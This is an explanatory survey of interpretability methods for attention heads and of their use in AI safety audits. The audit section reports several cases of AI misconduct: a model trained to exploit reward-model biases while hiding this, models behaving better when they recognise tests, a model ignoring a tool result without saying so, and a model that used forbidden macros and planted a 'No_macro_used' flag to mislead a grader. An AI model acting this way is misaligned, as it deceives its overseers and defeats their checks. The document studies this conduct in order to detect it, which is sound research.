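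When asked whether a banana is a particular colour, Haiku answers "Yes" if the question suggests yellow and "No" if it suggests red. Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the suggestion, but they found no clear evidence of this. Features on "banana" fed into both answers, and the answers differed because of which heads carried the information, not because of differences between those features.

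One group, which they call *concordance heads*, attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and another, the *discordance heads*, does so when they clash. Yellow and banana features together raise the scores of the first group and lower those of the second, while red has the opposite effect. When the researchers suppressed a yellow feature and added a red one in the queries of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to help check whether 18 + 5 = 23. A graph with frozen attention could not have revealed this mechanism because it leaves out how attention patterns are computed, which is the main difference between the two prompts.

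These cases are good evidence that feature pairs can explain attention in a production model, but there are only a handful of them, and Kamath and colleagues give no success rate. The method also explains attention scores better than attention patterns, because researchers can inspect the scores of competing tokens but have to search by hand for the ones that matter. In a multiple-choice question, heads attended to the right option because of "correct answer" features, but error nodes hid most of the information that those features drew from other tokens.

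The labels given to heads may not hold in general either. Kamath and colleagues name a head after its role on one prompt and expect it to have other roles on other prompts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, May 2026) introduced an interactive tool for investigating individual heads.

### Replacing a few heads with thousands

The OpenMOSS group trained a new attention layer to imitate the original, much as a transcoder imitates an MLP layer. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, call their method *low-rank sparse attention*, or Lorsa. It has thousands of heads per layer, each of which reads a single direction w_v and writes a single direction w_o. The strength of a head's output at position i is

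zᵢ = Aᵢ₁(w_v · x₁) + Aᵢ₂(w_v · x₂) + … + Aᵢᵢ(w_v · xᵢ)

At each token, Lorsa keeps only the heads with the largest z and adds up their outputs z · w_o. Training minimises the difference between this sum and the original layer's output. Each term of z measures how much one earlier token contributed to the output.

The heads are narrow only in what they move. When He and colleagues made the query and key spaces smaller than in the original model, performance dropped considerably. They kept the original size and saved parameters by making groups of heads share the same W_Q and W_K. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, each group has 64 heads:

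| Model | Original heads per layer | Lorsa heads per layer | Separate QK circuits | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | about 6,000 | 96 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | about 32,000 | 256 | 128 |

Jermyn et al. at Anthropic had earlier tried a similar replacement layer. They pushed both the QK and the OV circuits towards low rank and found some interpretable heads, but couldn't solve the training problems. He et al. strictly limited the rank of only the OV circuits, and trained replacements for every layer of both models.

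Many Lorsa heads have clear roles. One predicts "you" when "you" followed the current word earlier in the text, and it corresponds about equally to two heads of the original layer. About a quarter of the Lorsa heads are spread over several original heads in this way. In Llama, three Lorsa heads together identify the first number in "36+62=". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to final digits of 4, 5 or 6, and one to final digits of 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three.

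He and colleagues also used a language model to score how easily people could understand Lorsa heads and SAE features in Pythia. Across 24 comparisons, Lorsa scored better in six, worse in three and about the same in 15. This makes Lorsa a credible way to describe what attention moves, and it works across heads in a model with eight billion parameters.

Lorsa reveals much less about why the original heads attend where they do. Each Lorsa QK circuit is as wide as an original one and is shared by a group of heads, so it needs its own explanation. It may also differ from the original, because Lorsa is trained only to match the layer's output, and He and colleagues confirm that its QK circuits are not just copies. Lorsa therefore faces the same objection as transcoders, because it could produce the right output while attending for different reasons than the original heads. Most Lorsa heads are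 also inactive, and early attempts to find heads that work together through their queries and keys failed.

Other researchers work on the QK side directly. Jermyn and colleagues propose training separate encoders for queries and keys, with each query feature able to interact only with the key feature of the same number. This would replace the long list of feature pairs with a much shorter one. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) look for small subspaces in which matching query and key features produce high scores. They find such subspaces in large language models for categories of meaning and for *binding*, which links items that belong together in a text.

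### The same kind of sum from pieces of the weights

Parameter decomposition gives another way to split a score. Suppose a method has split the query and key matrices into rank-one pieces. For one head,

W_Q = Σ u_c v_cᵀ and W_K = Σ u′_d v′_dᵀ

A query is then a sum of vectors u_c, each multiplied by how strongly its piece reads the activation at position i. A key is a similar sum for position j. Their dot product is

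sᵢⱼ = (Σ u_c (v_c · xᵢ)) · (Σ u′_d (v′_d · xⱼ)) = Σ (v_c · xᵢ)(u_c · u′_d)(v′_d · xⱼ)

where the last sum covers every pair of a query piece c and a key piece d. Each term is a product of three numbers. The outer two depend on the text, while the middle one depends only on the weights. Kamath and colleagues split the activations and leave W_QK whole, whereas here the weights are split and the activations stay whole.

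The vectors v read from the residual stream, which all heads share, but each head has its own section of u_c and u′_d. A single pair of query and key pieces can therefore act in several heads at once, and the derivation doesn't confine a mechanism to one head. For example, if the query piece reads 2, the key piece reads 3, and the middle number is 0.5 in one head and 0.1 in another, the pair adds 3 to the first head's score and 0.6 to the second's.

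The four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed also uses *rotary position embeddings*, which rotate queries and keys by angles set by their positions. This changes the middle number to u_cᵀ R u′_d, where R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two tokens. For two identical vectors of length one in a plane that turns by 30 degrees per token, this number would be 1 at distance zero, 0.87 at distance one, 0 at distance three and −1 at distance six. (A real head combines many planes that turn at different speeds.) The same two pieces can therefore increase attention to recent tokens and reduce it to distant ones.

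### Attention to the previous token

Many language models have a head that attends mainly to the previous token. In the four-layer model, the clearest example is in the second attention layer (layer 1). This head gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, but other heads in the layer also attend to recent tokens.

Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to two subcomponents, 1.attn.q:316 in the query matrix and 1.attn.k:329 in the key matrix. Each is the largest subcomponent in its matrix. The first is needed on 96.7% of tokens and the second on 99.8%. Both have their largest weights in the clearest previous-token head and substantial weights in other heads. In several heads, their interaction is strong at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones.

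When the researchers ablated query subcomponents one at a time, only ablating q:316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. They then removed only the contribution of the pair q:316 and k:329 from the attention scores, and attention to recent tokens disappeared in every head that had attended to them at least moderately. The second test is more specific, because ablating q:316 also removes its interactions with other key subcomponents.

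It is less clear why several heads do this together. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the parts of the residual stream that the heads' OV circuits read and write. The heads seem to read mostly different information from the recent tokens, so together they may let the layer move more information than one head could. But the differences from chance were small, and the researchers describe the evidence as weak.

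The subcomponent q:316 also works with 1.attn.k:119, which is needed on punctuation, line breaks and some common words, to direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text. Almost every head in the layer shows this interaction, with different heads attending over different distances. This might help the model close brackets or keep track of lists, but nobody has traced how later layers use the information.

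A narrower case involves copulas, verbs such as "is" and "seems". The query subcomponent 1.attn.q:308 activates strongly on most of them, but it usually matters only after words such as "it" or "there". This is because, in the formula, a strong query activation adds nothing unless a matching key subcomponent is also strongly active. One such key subcomponent responds to "it", and together the two detect "it" followed by a copula. The detector is rather crude and can connect a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. It operates mainly in one head, with a small contribution from another.

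The ablations are good evidence that the previous-token mechanism spans multiple heads. They are less informative about whether q:316 is a single mechanism, because VPD's masks can hardly separate two jobs that are both needed on almost every token. The sparsity penalty also favours combining the two jobs if one rank-one piece can do both.

### A known circuit in GPT-2

Cao and colleagues tested ASPD on GPT-2 small's circuit for *indirect object identification*, which Wang and colleagues had mapped in 2022. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. *S-inhibition heads* then steer later heads away from the repeated name, and *name mover heads* copy the other one.

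ASPD found pieces that match these roles without training on the circuit. In one head that detects repetition, a piece of the output matrix responds to repeated names and tokens. Another head attends from the second "John" to the word after the first one, mainly because of a query piece for names and a key piece for tokens that follow a name. Deleting these two pieces removed the attention pattern entirely. Cao and colleagues found that the outputs of these two heads contribute strongly to pieces of an S-inhibition head in layer 8.

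In that head, the researchers examined the attention from the final "to" to the second "John". Much of the score comes from a query piece for prepositions and a key piece for names, which responds more strongly to repeated names. When the researchers deleted both pieces from the original matrices and recalculated the pattern, attention to "John" fell substantially. This test changes GPT-2's own weights, so it does not rely on a replacement layer. It shows that the two pieces help direct the head's attention, but the researchers did not measure the effect on the model's final choice of name.

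A GPT-2 head that attends to the previous token can be compared with VPD. Pieces that are active on nearly all tokens of the prompt account for the strongest pairs, but pieces for names and for words following names also contribute. Deleting these more specific pieces caused the largest drop in attention from "went" to "John". The head is known for a simple positional rule, but it also depends partly on what the previous token is.

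The analysis covers a single prompt, and Cao and colleagues used the earlier map to choose which heads and positions to examine. It therefore tests whether ASPD can add detail to a known circuit, not whether it can discover one. They found no piece for a token that follows "John" specifically and none for "Mary", so parts of the explanation apply to names in general. Several pieces have similar descriptions although only a few of them matter, which could be a sign of feature splitting. Activation-oriented work had already examined the same circuit closely, and *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) had identified features through which its heads communicate. ASPD adds the link to individual pieces of the weights.

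### How much VPD has achieved

Bushnaq and colleagues write that their approach gives a satisfying decomposition of attention computations that may involve several heads, "perhaps for the first time". The earlier methods are weaker on different points:

| Method | Largest model used for the attention analysis | Why heads attend | Behaviour spread over heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature pairs (Kamath and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Explains scores on one prompt | Lists each head's contribution |
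| Lorsa (He and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | Mostly unexplained | Learns units that can combine several heads |
| VPD | 67 million parameters | Explains scores through pairs of weight pieces | One pair can act in several heads |
| ASPD | GPT-2 small | Explains scores on one prompt | Traces connections between heads |

Unlike the activation-first methods, VPD produces pieces that come from the model's own query and key matrices, are the same for every prompt and can extend over several heads. A researcher can read much of a pair's effect, including how it changes with distance, from the weights before choosing a text. If a "satisfying" account is one with all these properties, the claim to be first is reasonable.

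But the evidence for it is narrow. The detailed work covers three behaviours in one attention layer of a four-layer model, and two of them depend on the same query piece, which is almost always active. Most scores in this layer seem to involve at least one such piece. Bushnaq and colleagues have not studied how the pieces interact across attention layers, and they say they have "barely scratched the surface" even in this small model. Their comparison with transcoders covered only the MLP layers, so it doesn't show whether VPD explains attention better than feature pairs or Lorsa on the same model.

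Researchers can already use Lorsa to find out what information a large model moves between tokens, with the same caution they would apply to any trained replacement. To find out why Haiku attended to a particular word, they can use feature pairs and test the result by intervening. VPD has the greatest advantage for studying mechanisms that recur across prompts and heads, though so far only in a very small model.

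Even there, a sum of pairs explains only the attention scores before the softmax. VPD's syntax-boundary pair raises the scores of distant punctuation in most heads, yet several of those heads attend only to nearby boundaries. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that other pairs may outweigh it in the softmax, but they have not identified which ones.

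## Which approach helps a safety audit

A safety audit examines a model, ideally before release, for goals and behaviours that could make it dangerous. Auditors want to find problems that nobody thought to test for. They also need some idea of what they have missed and how the model will behave on inputs unlike those they tried. Talking to the model is not enough, because it may conceal a goal or behave better when it recognises a test.

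Activation methods have a mixed record on such tasks. The practical results of parameter decomposition so far are mainly small editing experiments.

### A model with a planted objective

Researchers can test auditing tools by hiding something in a model and asking others to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic introduced these *auditing games* in 2025 with a model that had a hidden objective. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku whose training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study lists 52 biases supposedly shared by all *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during training. Some are harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and others are harmful, such as an aversion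 to recommending a visit to the doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the 52 biases and to conceal this.

To win, an auditor has to discover that the model has learned about the supposed biases and is exploiting them. Odd recipes are only a symptom of this.

SAEs can help with this, but perhaps not in the way their developers hoped. In a later experiment by Bricken and colleagues, automated agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the SAE's training data left out the documents about the fictional study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the successful SAE may have worked mostly as a complicated search engine for incriminating text. A developer can search its own training data directly, and an outside auditor may have no access to that data.

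Gaps in a dictionary are also hard to notice. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built a synthetic test with known features, and SAEs recovered only 9% of them. The figure for a real model could be quite different. Still, an auditor who finds no feature for a dangerous concept can't conclude that the model doesn't represent it.

### Google DeepMind's doubts about SAEs

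Auditors who already know what to look for can train a linear probe on examples of it. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could improve on this method for detecting harmful intent in prompts to a Gemma 2 model with nine billion parameters. They expected a probe that used only a few SAE features to pick up fewer accidental patterns in its training data, and so to work better on unfamiliar prompts.

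The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some test prompts contained new *jailbreaks*, which are instructions meant to trick a model into complying with a harmful request. Others only looked harmful, for example because they asked the model to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters.

The ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe with a single SAE feature could not fit the training set. A probe with about 20 features did well on prompts like its training prompts, but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. It too did worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

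The SAE did help them clean up their data. From its features, they saw that harmful and harmless training prompts differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in brackets. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which tested SAEs on many probing tasks, reports that simpler methods can find such problems about as well. It also reports no consistent benefit from adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary ones.

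These experiments are weak evidence about discovery because the researchers had chosen the property in advance. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect dictionary might do badly if the model has no single feature for harmful intent and a linear probe succeeds by combining many weaker clues. They nevertheless gave SAE research a lower priority, and they doubted that related methods such as transcoders would transform the field either. They kept SAEs as a tool for investigating puzzling behaviour, citing the auditing game as one example.

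In December 2025, the same team set out a broader position in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The paper recommends that researchers choose a *proxy task*, a measurable problem on today's models that resembles one they expect to face later. It recommends that they then try the simplest methods first and develop complicated ones only when those fail.

Its main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for this *evaluation awareness* from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from one pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it. (The post concedes that it is hard to rule out side effects of such an intervention.)

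By this standard, a lower reconstruction error or a more robust decomposition counts as progress only if it helps with some task. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that researchers can rarely predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that once a field measures progress by performance on tasks, it stops trying to understand the models.

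The DeepMind team allows curiosity-driven work but aims to limit the initial exploration to about two weeks, after which researchers should look for a proxy task or move on. Parameter decomposition took over a year to get from toy models to a small language model, so a strict version of this rule might have ended it early. That does not show the work will prove useful, however, and an auditor with a release date has good reason to prefer a probe that already works.

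### Explaining activations in plain language

Some newer methods use one language model to describe the activations of another. These methods compete with both strategies because they give an auditor a readable answer without decomposing anything.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned language models to answer questions about activations. To use such an oracle, a researcher copies an activation v from the model under study and adds it to the oracle's residual stream h at a placeholder token:

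h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The rescaling gives the added vector the same length as h, so the oracle can receive vectors of very different sizes, including differences between two activations. The rest of the prompt is an ordinary question.

The training data contain questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and tasks that involve predicting the words before or after an activation. Training took 10 H100 hours for a model with eight billion parameters, a small fraction of the time estimated for a cross-layer transcoder on a model of similar size.

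Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that conceal information. One test used 20 models that help a user guess a word but never say it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, where a model follows an encoded instruction without revealing it, the scores were 59% and 52%, respectively. But methods without access to the internals remained competitive. On one of the three tasks, the best of them beat the oracle by starting a sentence such as "The secret is" and letting the model finish it.

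The oracles can also compare a model before and after fine-tuning. Karvonen and colleagues gave an oracle the difference between the two models' activations on the same harmless prompt. When the model had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the oracle identified that topic, although neither the prompt nor the question mentioned it. An auditor could use this method to look for unwanted effects of fine-tuning.

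An oracle's correct answer is hard to interpret. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from the text alone. In that case, an auditor could learn as much by reading the text carefully. Reconstruction can't fully explain the success with the secret words, because they never appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the oracles' scores by 10 points, and that some answers were made up but stated confidently.

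Their own method, the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), does not need a question. One model, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a short text z. A second model, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises

L = ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstruction. The idea is the same as in an SAE, with a few paragraphs of text instead of a list of active features. Nothing in this loss requires the text to be readable or true. To get readable text, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train the verbaliser to produce summaries, then use reinforcement learning to improve the reconstruction, with a penalty that keeps the text from drifting too far. The finished NLAs account for 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

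The explanations regularly contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. Claims were more reliable when they were about general themes rather than specifics, or when they recurred at several tokens. Auditors can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they can't check claims about what the model is planning that way.

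Some NLA explanations correspond to something that affects the model's output. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions said that even numbers would be rewarded. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the NLA explanations mentioned it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often.

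They also repeated the hidden-objective game, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. This time, neither the NLA nor the SAE was trained on the documents about the fictional study.

| Training data the auditor could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Auditor could find the root cause | No reliable improvement |
| Pretraining data only | No improvement, since searching alone worked well | No reliable improvement |
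| All training data | Root cause found more often | No reliable improvement |

The auditors with an SAE found features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias. The NLA could describe that idea without seeing the documents again because it started as a copy of the audited model, which had learned about the study. A developer could also start an NLA from a copy of the audited model in a real audit.

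The result probably overstates how well an auditor would do on an unfamiliar model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA trained at a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models. The researchers also adjusted the grading to give credit for evidence from the model's internals. The NLA helped the auditor explain the behaviours it had noticed but did not help it find significantly more.

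### Interpretability in audits of released models

Developers now use these methods on models they intend to release. In the system card published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic says it experimented with activation oracles, attribution graphs and SAE features as practical tools in its alignment assessment.

NLAs helped researchers investigate why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. For one such prompt, the explanations referred to Russian long before the model began its Russian answer, and before the prompt gave any obvious hint of Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples.

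In another case, researchers combined several methods to investigate why Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the results of its tools, a problem that an automated behavioural test had already found. Given a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492, the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance. An attribution graph built from SAE features supported this, and showed the model attending more strongly to its own answer than to the calculator's. An NLA alone could not have traced these competing influences. The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

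The evidence about Claude Mythos Preview is more alarming but less certain. The model was told not to use macros in a programming task, but it used one anyway and added a variable named "No_macro_used" with the value "True". NLA explanations described this as a way to mislead a grader. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, states that NLAs revealed the model was thinking about how to avoid detection. The full paper says only that the explanations suggest such reasoning, which is a safer claim because NLAs often invent details. The audit also used an SAE, and *White-Box Interpretability*, a third party's notes on the system card, lists features labelled "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

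Activation methods may help auditors most by detecting evaluation awareness that a model does not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each response by Opus 4.6 and counted the response as aware if the NLA explanation for any sampled token referred to a test. This method flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, both conversations about designing tests. More than 5% of responses were counted as aware in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never mentioned being tested.

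The researchers could not check these results against the model's actual beliefs, so they tested how the measured awareness changed under different conditions. It fell, or at least did not rise, when they made the prompts more realistic. It also rose or fell as expected when they steered the model's activations towards or away from evaluation awareness. The measure still misses cases. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected less awareness than the model had openly expressed.

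Such measurements address a weakness of other audit methods. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that monitoring a model's written reasoning misses whatever the model doesn't write down, and that Anthropic therefore underestimates evaluation awareness.

Potts (2025) wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that he still had no success story for interpretability in AI safety. People noticed from GPT-4o's behaviour that it had become excessively flattering, and as far as the public knows, OpenAI fixed the problem without studying any circuit. If his own reputation depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely mainly on large teams trying to provoke bad behaviour and use interpretability to support them.

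The 2026 audits are a partial answer to him, since researchers used NLAs to find a real fault in the training data. But answering in the wrong language is a minor problem, and Anthropic has published selected cases without saying how often its tools failed. The cases do not yet show that interpretability has caught a serious danger that behavioural testing would have missed.

### Editing emoticons by hand

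Parameter-first researchers hope that understanding weights will let them change a model precisely. Auditors could use such edits to test an explanation or to remove an unwanted behaviour. Cao and colleagues found that edits with ASPD were better targeted than random ones, although most of the ASPD edits' effect fell on other features. Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to try a small but complete edit, aiming to make their four-layer model turn every emoticon into a surprised face, ":o".

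The edit can't simply replace the token that follows a colon, because colons have many other uses. In an MLP output matrix, Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents that are active on the first character of an emoticon and hardly anywhere else. They chose one of these, u vᵀ, left the direction v that it reads unchanged, and replaced the direction it writes:

u vᵀ → −α ô vᵀ

Here ô is a unit vector that raises the score of the token "o", and α sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is there because v · x is negative when this subcomponent is active. For example, if v · x = −2 and α = 3, the edited subcomponent adds 6ô to the residual stream.

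For comparison, they trained *LoRAs*, low-rank changes to a weight matrix that are a standard way to fine-tune a model. The training rewarded predicting "o" after the start of an emoticon and penalised changes to other predictions. They then compared how strongly each method promoted "o" with how much it changed the model's behaviour elsewhere.

| LoRA trained on | Side effects on the 20 tokens before and after | Side effects across the whole dataset |
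|---|---|---|
| 10 examples | LoRA better than the manual edit | Manual edit better |
| 947 examples | LoRA better than the manual edit | LoRA better |

The manual edit therefore performed worse than ordinary fine-tuning once there were enough examples. Bushnaq and colleagues call this case "cherry picked" because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents. They also tried only the first editing technique that came to mind, and expect other techniques to do better.

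The test was also narrow because it measured success only on tokens where the chosen subcomponent is active, so it does not show how well the edit works on emoticons handled by the other five subcomponents. The decomposition also helped the LoRAs by identifying the tokens for their training examples.

Bushnaq and colleagues see more promise in cases where correctly labelled examples are hard to get, or where people need to understand the change. An auditor who doesn't know what a hidden behaviour looks like has no examples to train a LoRA on. But the emoticon experiment started with a behaviour the researchers already knew about, so it tests editing rather than discovery.

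### What fine-tuning changed

Bushnaq and colleagues propose two uses of VPD that would be closer to auditing, but have not tested either. Because training steps and subcomponents are both directions in parameter space, a researcher could describe a training step as strengthening some known subcomponents, weakening or modifying others, and adding something new. If the subcomponents already have labels, this description might reveal what the model is learning from the step.

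The second proposal is to apply VPD to the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning:

D = W_after − W_before

In the hidden-objective game, D would contain everything the last stages of training added, including whatever made the model act on the biases. An activation oracle can already compare models before and after fine-tuning, but only on the prompts an auditor chooses, whereas the weight difference is the same for every prompt.

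Neither proposal is certain to give readable results. The 38,912 subcomponents of the four-layer model can cover at most 0.14% of the possible directions in its 28 million decomposed weights. Strengthening and weakening them could therefore describe only a tiny fraction of possible changes, although real training steps may well be concentrated in that fraction. If a description also allows changes to what subcomponents read and write, it can account for almost any update, but usually in many ways. Researchers would again need a rule for choosing among these descriptions. They could start with a model like the one in the auditing game, where the right answer is known.

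### Behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Bushnaq and colleagues give one main reason to study weights: transcoder-based explanations make it hard to predict how a model will behave on a different kind of text. They expect explanations based on pieces of the model's own weights to make this easier to predict.

The identity matrix is an example of this advantage. In the split e₁e₁ᵀ + e₂e₂ᵀ, one piece handles the input (1, 0) and the other handles (0, 1). The outputs of the two pieces also add up to the right output on a new input such as (1, 1), which a lookup table for the first two inputs would not guarantee.

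VPD has only part of this advantage, because the network that predicts its causal importances was trained on a particular collection of text, and its predictions could be wrong on inputs unlike that text. Gao and colleagues still provide the best demonstration that reading weights can predict a new failure. They predicted that their sparse model would miscount brackets in long lists. But they had trained that model to be readable, and the failure was not dangerous.

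The objection that weights mean nothing for safety until someone knows what inputs they act on is especially serious in an audit, because the auditor may not have the inputs that matter most. Suppose a model behaves normally until it reads a secret phrase. Activation methods may show nothing unusual until an auditor happens to use the phrase in a prompt. The weights contain the mechanism, so in principle an auditor could find it without the phrase. But if the phrase never occurs in the text used for VPD, every part of the mechanism can be removed without changing the output on that text. Nothing then causes VPD to separate the mechanism from the rest of the weights, and the auditor has no passages from which to label it. Agents whose SAE was trained without the documents about reward models faced a similar problem.
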